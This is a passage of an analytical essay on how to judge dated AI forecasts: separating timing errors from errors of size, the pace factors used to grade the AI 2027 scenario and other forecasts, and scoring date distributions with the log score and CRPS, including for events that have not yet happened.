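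Warping can remove the penalty for a wrong speed as easily as for a wrong date. If someone predicts that AI will pass through a series of levels in five years and it takes ten, warping can stretch the forecast to fit almost perfectly. It will also match a one-period jump to a ten-period plateau. Haben and colleagues rejected the method for household data partly because it merges repeated peaks with little or no penalty.

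It seems better to report size and timing errors separately than to use a method that trades one for the other without showing it. The competition described in *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) gave separate scores for the size of each day's peak, its hour, and the shape of demand around it. A peak forecast for 8 pm that came at 6 pm had a timing error of two hours, whatever its size. This is easy for electricity because every day has a peak. Where events are less clear, a judge can draw a curve that shows how much size error remains for each amount of time shift allowed, as Frías-Paredes, Mallor-Giménez and colleagues do in *Assessing energy forecasting inaccuracy by simultaneously considering temporal and absolute errors*.

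### How well economists time recessions

Recessions are a good test of timing because they have dates and economists have forecast many of them. An and colleagues collected private-sector growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession as predicted if the average forecast for that year's growth was below zero.

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) |
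|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The earliest forecasts were right about the sign of growth in 88.1% of all years, slightly less often than a forecaster who never predicted a recession would have been (88.3%). Their Henriksson-Merton sum is 1.03, where 1 means no skill. The sum rises to 1.74 by October of the recession year, when the year is nearly over.

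By October of the year before, economists had already lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but not by enough. Growth still came in 4.8 percentage points below the average forecast. An and colleagues found almost the same pattern in the International Monetary Fund's forecasts.

Wrong timing explains few of the recessions these economists missed. A recession predicted for the wrong year would show up as a false alarm as well as a miss, and the April forecasts had 148 misses but only eight false alarms. Even if all eight were real recessions with the wrong date, 140 misses would remain. However, the forecasts extend only to the end of the following year, so they don't show whether anyone expected a recession later than that.

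The much smaller record from the 1950s and early 1960s was similar. Mincer and Zarnowitz examined 14 American forecasts for years in which national output fell, and half missed the fall. Forecasters also underestimated two-thirds of the rises. Some of this caution is reasonable, because Mincer and Zarnowitz show that even unbiased and efficient forecasts tend to understate changes. But it means that sudden rises and sudden falls both surprise forecasters. In the later sample, forecasts for boom years were still about 1.5 points too low when made in December of the same year.

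### Why a delay and a wrong level look the same on an exponential

Recessions can be dated because growth changes sign. Many AI measures instead grow at a roughly constant exponential rate, and this makes a timing error impossible to distinguish from a size error. Suppose a quantity Q starts at Q₀ and doubles every D months:

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/D)

A forecast that is early by L months gives, for every date t, the value that the quantity will actually reach at t + L:

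F(t) = Q₀ × 2^((t + L)/D) = 2^(L/D) × Q(t)

The factor 2^(L/D) doesn't depend on t. A forecast that is early by L months is therefore identical to one that has the right dates but is too high by a constant factor k, where

k = 2^(L/D), or L = D × log₂(k)

If the quantity doubles every 7 months, as forecast, a forecast that is four times too high is also 14 months early, since four is two doublings. It could equally be described as 7 months early and too high by a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast and the outcome are parallel straight lines, and the judge may measure the gap between them vertically or horizontally. More data won't separate the timing error from the size error, because the forecast will be four times too high at every new observation.

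A forecaster who says "I was right, but 14 months early" and a critic who says "you exaggerated fourfold" are thus describing the same record. If the growth continues, a planner doesn't need to settle their argument, because either way each level arrives 14 months after its forecast date.

A mismatch of definitions can also look like a timing error. METR's 80% time horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If a judge compared a perfect forecast of the 50% horizon with measurements of the 80% horizon, the forecast would appear 14 to 18 months early, assuming horizons double every seven months.

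### What can separate them

A turning point distinguishes a timing error from an error of size, because multiplying a forecast by a constant changes the height of a peak but not its date. Saturation also distinguishes them, but it takes longer. Suppose the share of firms using an AI tool starts at 1% and follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%, with the odds doubling every year. One forecaster predicts the same curve two years late, and another predicts a quarter of the actual share in every year. Their forecasts are nearly identical at first, but the late one eventually approaches 100% while the other levels off near 25%.

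| Year | Actual share | Forecast two years late | Forecast a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 56% | 24% | 14% |
| 12 | 98% | 91% | 24% |

For the first three years, nobody can tell the two forecasts apart. By year 12, the forecast with the timing error is nearly right, while the one with the size error is still wrong by a factor of four. So early in an S-curve, there is no more evidence that a forecaster has only the timing wrong than that they have the size wrong.

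An independent measurement of the starting level can show sooner which kind of error occurred. Mincer and Zarnowitz point out that economists often don't know the current value of what they are forecasting, because the latest figures are preliminary. They call the resulting mistakes "base errors", and compare both predicted levels and predicted changes with what happened. Suppose a forecaster assumed that the time horizon was 8 hours on the day of the forecast, and careful measurement later puts it at 2 hours. The forecast was then four times too high from the start, because the forecaster was wrong about the present. If they had the starting level right and the forecast later became four times too high, growth must have slowed or stopped for a while in between. A 14-month stall followed by a return to the old pace would produce that gap, and it would be a true delay.

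Comparing several series also helps to tell the two errors apart. If AI progress as a whole is 14 months behind a forecast, a quantity that doubles every 7 months will be a factor of 4 below its forecast, one that doubles every 14 months a factor of 2, and one that doubles every 28 months a factor of about 1.4. Separate mistakes about starting levels would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so the judge can convert each gap into months and check whether the results agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the series all depend on the same thing, such as the supply of chips. Estimates of how fast events are moving relative to AI 2027, a dated scenario of AI progress, also use a comparison across several quantities.

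A wrong growth rate is much easier to identify, since two exact measurements are enough. Dividing the later value by the earlier one cancels the starting level and leaves only the growth. Suppose a forecaster starts from the correct horizon of 2 hours and expects it to double every 7 months, but it actually doubles every 10. The horizon reaches 8 hours after 20 months instead of 14, and 32 hours after 40 months instead of 28. The timing error grows from 6 months to 12, whereas a constant delay would stay the same. If the judge takes logarithms before applying Mincer and Zarnowitz's split, a constant delay falls entirely in the mean component, and a wrong growth rate shows up in the slope component.

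Real measurements are less exact. If each one could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the ratio of two could be wrong by a factor of 2.25. To be sure whether the doubling time was 7 or 10 months, a judge would then need two observations about 55 months apart, which is long enough for the growth expected from the shorter doubling time to be about five times (2.25 squared) the growth expected from the longer one.

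## Measuring how fast events run against a dated scenario

Judges can check a forecast against more evidence when it puts dates on many different quantities. The best-known AI forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own coding and then its own research. By the end of 2027, OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story includes figures for revenue, computing power, benchmark scores and the speed of AI research.

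The authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, grades the scenario with a pace factor, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the forecast speed. A factor of 50% means events run half as fast as forecast.

### From a story to a speed

The forecaster first writes a trajectory specific enough to be proven wrong. Later, they check whether events are roughly following it. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving relative to the trajectory and adjust the remaining dates to match.

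Suppose the scenario has a quantity reaching some level m months after publication, and it actually takes n months. Then

pace factor = m / n

and an event that the scenario places M months after publication should arrive after M / (pace factor) months.

In AI 2027, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after the scenario was published, and superintelligence arrives at the end of that year, about 33 months after publication. If events run at 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months.

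| Pace factor | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

An error in the factor shifts later dates more than earlier ones. Lowering the factor from 75% to 60% delays automated coding by seven months and superintelligence by eleven.

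### The February 2026 grading

The first full grading, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), gave as its main result that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. The graders averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute, and then averaged the categories. Different versions of that calculation gave 58% to 66%. Across the individual predictions, without grouping by category, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

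Much of the gap probably comes from compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have to average 53% to give a mean of 75%. The graders preferred the category figure because most of their uncertainty about AI timelines is about how capable a given amount of compute makes a model. That seems reasonable, but the same argument could justify leaving compute out altogether, which would lower the figure again.

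The individual items varied a great deal:

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast pace |

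The SWE-bench score started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the 13 points forecast. Other forecasters also overestimated progress on this benchmark. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81%.

OpenAI's valuation took six months from publication to reach the level the scenario predicted after two, which is about a third of the scenario's pace. But a private company's valuation changes only when investors buy shares, and over such short periods the date of one deal can change the ratio substantially. If OpenAI had completed the same deal in August, four months after publication, the pace would have been half the scenario's.

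The time-horizon item has two grades because the curve in the scenario's published graph was mistakenly drawn too steep. Measured against that curve, the pace was 0.66. Measured against a typical one of the forecasting model's trajectories with a superhuman coder in March 2027, it was 1.04, meaning the actual horizon rose slightly faster. The lower grade seems fairer as a score for what readers were told, while the higher one is better evidence of whether the model's reasoning was sound.

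### A starting point that was too high

AI research "uplift", the factor by which AI tools speed up the work, was one of the slowest items in the February grading, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate for early 2025. When they published AI 2027, they had not seen METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which open-source developers took longer with AI than without it. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original one for the start of the year. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said there had been significant progress during the year, which arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

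An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A forecaster believes that AI makes researchers 25% faster at the start of a year and expects this to double to 50% by the end. The speed-up is actually 10% at the start and 25% at the end. Because the final figure only equals the assumed starting point, the pace factor is zero and every later date moves to "never". But the true speed-up grew by a factor of 2.5, so the forecaster overestimated the level and slightly underestimated the growth. With exponential growth, an error in level is also a delay, here of one year, but it gives no reason to expect further delays.

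### The August regrading

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Kokotajlo used about 75% as a single figure. At that pace, they wrote, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. (They define this as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.)

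The team had changed the list of predictions in the meantime. They dropped the old ones, in particular the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures. They also left out the compute budget of China's largest AI company because they had too little data, and they split uplift into separate figures for public and internal models. Dropping SWE-bench removed a very slow prediction, and dropping the old compute figures removed several that were mostly on pace. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress.

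There is another reason to be careful with the rise. If events fall L months behind and then run at exactly the scenario's speed, the pace factor measured t months after publication is

(t − L) / t

which climbs towards 100% as time passes. At the end of 2025, nine months after publication, a pace of 65% meant a delay of about three months. If the delay had stayed at three months, the pace factor would have been about 80% in August 2026, in the middle of the new range. So the two gradings are consistent with a slow start in 2025 followed by progress at full speed. In that case automated coding would be due around April 2027, four months earlier than dividing by 75% suggests.

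A judge could tell a lasting slowdown from a one-off delay by measuring the pace since the previous grading instead of since publication. The judge would need to grade the same list of predictions each time.

### Why the factor may not stay constant

Rescaling the dates also assumes that the scenario is right about what drives progress. In AI 2027, progress until 2026 depends mainly on money, chips and human researchers. Then AI begins to speed up AI research considerably, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. The pace in 2025 is evidence about the first period, but it is much weaker evidence of how strong this feedback will be, and the scenario's dates for late 2027 depend mostly on that strength.

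The February graders made one such correction themselves, because they expected growth in training compute and the research workforce to slow. Simple rescaling put the period from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, while their own model put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Weaker feedback than the scenario assumes would delay the end date further, and stronger feedback could make up for a slow start.

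### Five months ahead by another measure

In November the team concluded that events were ahead of the scenario on one measure, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

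Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That put events five months ahead of AI 2027 after 19 months, so the pace factor on this measure was 24/19, or about 126%. The result surprised them, since in August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Using several methods, they now estimated that a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace a company's whole human research staff, would arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028.

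This measure is closely related to the uplift item, which was one of the slowest in February. Some of the change to well ahead of schedule is probably real, since coding agents improved a lot in 2026. But a quantity that changes that much in nine months is too poorly measured to decide the grade of a whole scenario.

METR's estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, AI makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which would probably eliminate most or all of the five-month lead. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

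The share that METR attributes to AI is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, it would have made overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

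Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers differ even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make researchers roughly ten times as fast to double overall progress, and notes that Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve times. Tadepalli prefers a survey at OpenAI that asked researchers what they would give up to keep their current models rather than return to an older one. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this makes each researcher only 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 10% to 12% faster. The OpenAI question seems better because people find it easier to exaggerate a multiple than to say they would give up most of their colleagues, though it concerns a different company.

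### Authors as their own judges

All three assessments of AI 2027 come from the organisation that wrote it. The graders choose the predictions, the reference curve and the weights, and they can see the outcomes while they choose. They don't appear to have used this freedom to make their forecast look better. In February they published their calculations and put the lower of their averages in the headline.

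*Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent check, gave a more favourable result. It covered the predictions up to August 2025 and found that reality had caught up with nearly all of them by the end of September. A one-month delay after about six months implies a pace of a little over 80% of the scenario's. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) called AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Todd relied partly on Kokotajlo and colleagues' own 70–90% figure, but also pointed to revenue. They had predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

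A pace below 100% also means less than it seems to, because the authors did not expect 100% on average. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Co-author Eli Lifland said in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. That median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, which corresponds to an expected pace of 40% or less against the scenario's date of March 2027. A pace of 65% would therefore be faster than Lifland expected.

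### Events that were not late but different

Many of the scenario's events have no number attached, and in February the graders judged most of these to be on pace. As the scenario predicted, AI agents for everyday errands appeared in mid-2025 and few people used them, while coding agents did much better. Some of the correct predictions were easy to make. The graders acknowledged, for example, that their description of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

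The section for mid-2026 did worse. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes acquiring compute a high priority. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that they would probably have heard if this had happened. They thought the scenario was about right on how far Chinese models trail American ones, since the gap was about four months on one index and six in the scenario. But they judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security OpenBrain has by then in the scenario, which is meant to keep out organised criminals and disloyal employees.

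A pace factor can describe the missing consolidation only if the Chinese government eventually carries it out. If it never does, the scenario was wrong about direction, and rescaling the dates cannot correct that. At the end of 2026, nobody can tell whether the consolidation is late or will never happen.

Other differences from the scenario have no date. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but by the February grading the leading American company was at most two months ahead. The smaller lead could matter more than a delay, because it leaves a company less room to slow down for safety, which OpenBrain does in one of the story's two endings.

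The largest error among the quantitative predictions in August was about AI's prominence in the public's mind. The survey the authors had chosen as a measure showed no increase, although they thought AI had plainly become more prominent. In the discussion afterwards, one of them suggested that they should perhaps have left the item out, since public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster or slower. This is a good argument, but it would be more convincing if they had made it before the item scored badly.

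### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo had posted an earlier dated scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", online in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes AI year by year from 2022 to 2026, and it got the general direction right, predicting ever larger language models, popular chatbots and AI assistants by 2026.

Its individual dates were off in both directions. In the story, AI matches expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. Meta's program Cicero came close in November 2022, about 15 months after the forecast instead of about four years, a pace of roughly 300%. AI propaganda, which has a large part in the story, seems to have been less effective so far than Kokotajlo feared. Averaging the two would give readers little information about either.

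Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It argues that AGI by 2027, in the sense of models that can do the work of an AI researcher, is "strikingly plausible". The argument rests on Aschenbrenner's forecast that "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) would grow about tenfold a year, with more hardware and better algorithms each contributing half on a logarithmic scale. A judge can calculate the pace factor by dividing the measured growth rate by the forecast one. After a year, growth had roughly matched the forecast, and by mid-2026 investment was ahead of the essay's projections.

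Revenue is harder to grade. Aschenbrenner sketched an annual rate of about $100 billion for 2026. Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that rate by July, but only combined.

The essay was also plainly wrong about open models, which anyone can download. Aschenbrenner expected them to fade as American companies kept their methods secret, but by mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. His advice to lock down the laboratories depends heavily on secrecy preserving a lead, so this error matters more for policy than a one-year delay would. His main forecast, AGI by 2027, is still unresolved, as is his prediction that the American government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

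### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The company published few intermediate predictions, so outsiders had little to grade before then.

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He interpreted powerful AI as AI that can automate virtually all AI research, most remote scientific research within a given company, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Anthropic's forecast has failed.

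Greenblatt then worked backwards from March 2027 by compressing AI 2027's timeline into 60% of the time, a pace factor of about 167% from late 2025 onwards. On this schedule, AI makes research engineers almost three times as fast in June 2026 and about five times as fast in September. It fully automates their work in December and all AI research in February 2027.

Greenblatt gave this outcome a probability of about 6%, mainly because it required progress far above existing trends. By Greenblatt's extrapolation, METR's time horizon would reach only 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026, far short of automating an engineer's job. Greenblatt also argued that AI can speed up engineering quite a lot before overall AI progress gets much faster. A breakthrough could beat the trend, but ones that large seem to come about once a decade.

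Progress since then has been faster than Greenblatt expected, though apparently not as fast as Anthropic's forecast required. The 80% time horizon reached three hours in April 2026, about eight months early. Greenblatt had expected AI to complete huge, easy-to-check software projects from scratch around October or November. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written during 2026, Greenblatt conceded an error on this kind of work. Time horizons on it were around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and Greenblatt had expected them to be about four times longer.

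As of early December 2026, powerful AI in this sense has not arrived, and the "late 2026" half of the window is almost over. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra describes as AI making overall progress about twice as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But an AI that doubles the speed of research is some way from one that does the research alone. Lifland and colleagues expect that step in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz puts the chance a little under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

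If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, it would have taken 33 months from Anthropic's statement instead of about 24, or 73% of the forecast pace. Anthropic gave no probability for its forecast. Greenblatt assumed about 50%, in which case missing the date would be only weak evidence against the company's view of AI progress.

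## Scoring probabilities spread over possible dates

If Anthropic had spread probabilities over possible dates, a judge could have scored the whole spread with the log score or the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The two rules can rank forecasters differently, especially when one forecaster was confident about the date and missed it by a small margin.

### The log score

Let f(t) be the forecaster's probability density at date t, meaning the probability per year around that date. Someone who spreads 100% evenly over 30 years has a density of 1/30 throughout. If the event happens at date y,

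log score = ln f(y)

Higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits the rule to a 1952 paper by Good.

The logarithm gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus describes a naive alternative in which the score is the probability given to the outcome that happened. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can then expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by saying 80%, but 0.80 by saying 100%. With dates, forecasters would get the highest expected score under this rule by putting all their probability on the year they think most likely. Under the log score, someone who believes an event is 80% likely has an expected score of −0.50 for saying 80%, −0.64 for saying 95%, and minus infinity for saying 100%.

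The same holds for any distribution over dates. If a forecaster believes q(t) but reports p(t), the expected loss from misreporting is

∫ q(t) ln(q(t) / p(t)) dt

which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. That makes the log score proper.

### CRPS

Let F(t) be the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by date t. CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline:

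CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt

The term 1{t ≥ y} is 1 for deadlines at or after the event and 0 for earlier ones. A lower CRPS is better. CRPS is proper because the Brier score is proper. An honest F(t) gives the best expected score at every deadline, and therefore the best expected total.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a second form of the same score, which is easier to interpret:

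CRPS = (average distance between the forecast dates and y) − ½ × (average distance between two forecast dates)

The forecast dates are random draws from the forecaster's distribution. The first term alone would not be proper, because forecasters would get their best expected score by putting all their probability on their median date. The second term offsets the first term's penalty for spreading probability over several dates.

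The result is in years, and for a forecast of a single date it equals the size of the timing error. A judge can therefore use it to compare old point forecasts with modern distributions. The log score doesn't work for this comparison because a forecast of one exact date is almost certain to score minus infinity.

CRPS, however, can grow without limit when a forecast gives some probability to "never". If a forecaster leaves 15% for "never" and the event happens, each later yearly deadline adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the penalty. The judge therefore has to choose a last deadline, and moving it from 2045 to 2100 adds more than a year to the penalty.

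### A near miss that wins under one score and loses under the other

Suppose an event happens at the start of 2030. Forecaster A had spread probability evenly from the start of 2025 to the start of 2029, and forecaster B had spread it evenly from the start of 2025 to the start of 2055.

| | A (2025–2029) | B (2025–2055) |
|---|---|---|
| Density at the actual date | 0 | 1/30 |
| Log score (higher is better) | minus infinity | −3.40 |
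| Average distance from 2030 | 3.00 years | 10.83 years |
| Half the average distance between two forecast dates | 0.67 years | 5.00 years |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 2.33 years | 5.83 years |

Forecast A scores much better than the other forecast under CRPS but gets the worst possible log score. Both rules are proper, but proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

The log score depends only on the probability density a forecast gives to the actual date, so A gets the same score whether the event comes one year after the end of A's range or fifty. Under CRPS, each further year of delay adds one year to A's penalty, and B scores better than A only if the event comes after about March 2032.

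A could have avoided an infinite penalty by putting 95% on the same four years and spreading 5% evenly over the following 26. The log score would then have been −6.25, which is finite but still much worse than B's. If the event had instead come in 2027, this caution would have lowered A's score by only 0.05. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) explains the log score through a gambler who bets all their money in proportion to their probabilities. The score measures how fast the gambler's fortune grows. A gambler using A's original forecast would be bankrupt in 2030, while one using the more cautious forecast would still have money to bet.

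Statisticians disagree about whether a near miss deserves credit. Gneiting and Raftery cite José Bernardo's view that only the probability close to the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, and note that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) calls the choice "ultimately subjective".

Du objects that CRPS does not always reward forecasters for putting probability near the actual date. The penalty is smallest when the event comes at the forecaster's median date, even if the forecaster thought that date impossible. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone will come either in 2027–28, if current methods suffice, or in 2041–42, if they don't, and gives each period 50%. If the event comes at the start of 2028, their CRPS is 3.58 years. If it comes at the start of 2035, which they had ruled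 out, their CRPS is 3.33 years, a slightly better score. Gneiting and Raftery had thought sensitivity to distance especially desirable for forecasts with several peaks, but it seems to work worst for them. This is a drawback for AI, where people often expect a breakthrough either soon or much later.

The two rules can also treat overconfidence differently. Du compares two forecasts centred on the right value, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. Suppose the best possible forecast of a date has a standard deviation of 4 years, the wide forecast has one of 8 years, and the narrow forecast has one of 2. The wide forecast has the better expected log score (−3.12 against −3.61), but the narrow one has the better expected CRPS (2.44 years against 2.62). Du warns that this is not a general rule about wide and narrow forecasts.

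Du recommends always including the log score. That makes sense for deciding whose probabilities to believe, because the gap between two log scores shows how many times more probability one forecaster gave to what happened. But if each additional year of error does a planner about the same harm, CRPS reflects that harm better. A planner who needs only one date, such as the date that the event has a 10% chance of preceding, can score that date alone. Reporting both scores is easy, and a judge who chooses between them after the event can pick the winner.

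A proper scoring rule doesn't discourage overconfident forecasts from people who care more about coming first than about their average score. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes this as a weakness of contests with few questions, where strategic overconfidence can improve a forecaster's chance of winning. Someone who wants to be remembered for naming the year of AGI has a reason to report a narrow range whatever they believe, because few people remember forecasters who gave sensible wide ranges.

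### Measuring error in ratios of waiting time

When CRPS is measured in years, a forecast of 2 years for something that took 4 gets the same penalty as a forecast of 20 years for something that took 22. A judge who thinks the first mistake is worse can compute CRPS on the logarithm of the waiting time instead, so that forecasts off by the same ratio get the same penalty.

Measuring the wait on a logarithmic scale can reverse the result under CRPS. If A and B both made their forecasts at the start of 2025, the actual wait was five years. A's CRPS on this scale is 0.72 and B's is 0.63, so B now wins. A forecast of a single date would receive the same penalties if it got the wait wrong by a factor of 2.06 for A's score and 1.87 for B's.

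A loses because it put 25% on the first year. A prediction of six months or less is wrong by a factor of at least ten if the event takes five years. The 2045 date in B's forecast is 15 years too late, but a 20-year wait is only four times too long.

The ratio also depends on when the forecasters made their predictions. If A and B had given the same ranges a year earlier, A would be narrowly ahead, 0.53 to 0.56. A judge therefore needs the date of the forecast, which people often omit when they quote old predictions.

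The log score doesn't have this problem. Switching from years to months lowers B's score from −3.40 to −5.89, but it lowers every rival's finite score by the same amount, so the gaps don't change. Switching to the logarithm of the wait also shifts all finite scores equally. Du proves that this holds for any smooth change of scale, and shows that CRPS can reverse its ranking of two wind forecasts when wind speeds are converted to wind power.

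Measuring timing errors as ratios suits forecasts that got the growth rate wrong, while measuring them in years suits forecasts that were off by a constant delay. Ratios also make it easier to average over milestones, because when errors are measured in years, a single question about the 2060s can outweigh a dozen about the 2020s. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, offer another solution, a version of CRPS that does not depend on scale.

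### Scoring events that have not happened yet

Many of the most important AI forecasts are unresolved, and waiting for all of them to resolve will take decades. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know that each of those patients survived past the end of the study, but not by how long. Survival analysis deals with such data, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) describes how to extend several proper scores to it.

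The extended log score is simple. If the event happened at date y, before the cut-off date c, the score is still ln f(y). If it hasn't happened by the cut-off,

log score = ln(1 − F(c))

which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to "not yet".

Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 30% chance of happening before today, another expected it later and gave it 1%, and it hasn't happened. Their log scores are ln 0.7 = −0.36 and ln 0.99 = −0.01. The second forecaster is only slightly ahead, because both thought the event probably wouldn't have happened by now. The second gave this outcome 1.41 times the probability that the first did, which is weak evidence for the later forecast.

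Until the event happens, a forecaster who said "never" has the best possible score, ln 1 = 0. Suppose we score only whether the event happened by today, and the true chance of that was 30%. A forecaster who said 30% will still score worse than one who said 1% in seven cases out of ten. In the other three, the event happens and the 1% forecaster scores much worse. The expected scores are −0.61 for the 30% forecaster and −1.39 for the 1% forecaster, so the score is fair on average. But a judge with one pending event can't average over many outcomes, and ten pending AI milestones may not help much, because their timing tends to be correlated.

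Judges sometimes avoid unresolved forecasts by counting only the milestones that AI has already reached. This creates the opposite bias, favoring people who expected everything early, because the milestones already reached are the ones that came early.

Suppose there are 20 milestones, each equally likely to arrive at any time over 20 years, and five have arrived after the first five years. For each milestone, one forecaster correctly spread the probability evenly over the 20 years. A second forecaster, who expected the milestones too early, put 90% on the first five years, and a third, who expected them too late, put 1% there. Both spread the remaining probability over the other 15 years.

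| Total log score | Five reached | Fifteen pending | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | −8.6 | −34.5 | −43.1 |
| Correct forecaster | −15.0 | −4.3 | −19.3 |
| Late forecaster | −31.1 | −0.2 | −31.2 |

A forecaster who predicts dates that are too early scores best on milestones already reached, while one who predicts dates that are too late scores best on those still pending. The correct forecaster scores best only when the judge counts both. A fair review therefore has to start from the list of forecasts people made rather than a list of what AI has done.

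### The same correction for CRPS

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) applies the same cut-off to the forecast as to the observations. With a fixed review date, this means adding up the Brier scores only for deadlines up to that date. The answer for each deadline is "yes" if the event had happened by then and "no" otherwise.

An earlier method, the Survival-CRPS, also stopped at the cut-off for pending events, but used the full CRPS for events that had happened. Jonkers and colleagues, citing work by Rindt and others, note that this isn't proper in general. In a review held in 2027, for example, the Survival-CRPS counts the deadline of 2040 only if the event has already happened, in which case the answer is always "yes". Forecasters can't lose by exaggerating the chance of the event by 2040, so the method favours early dates,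 just as counting only the milestones reached does.

Stopping at the cut-off removes that incentive, but a review can still come too soon to give a useful ranking. Just before the event in 2030, A's penalty was already 2.33 years, because A had been certain the event would happen by 2029. B's was only 0.05 years. After the event, B's penalty grows with each passing deadline to which B had given too low a probability. With this version of CRPS, A scores better than B only if the review takes place after about November 2033.

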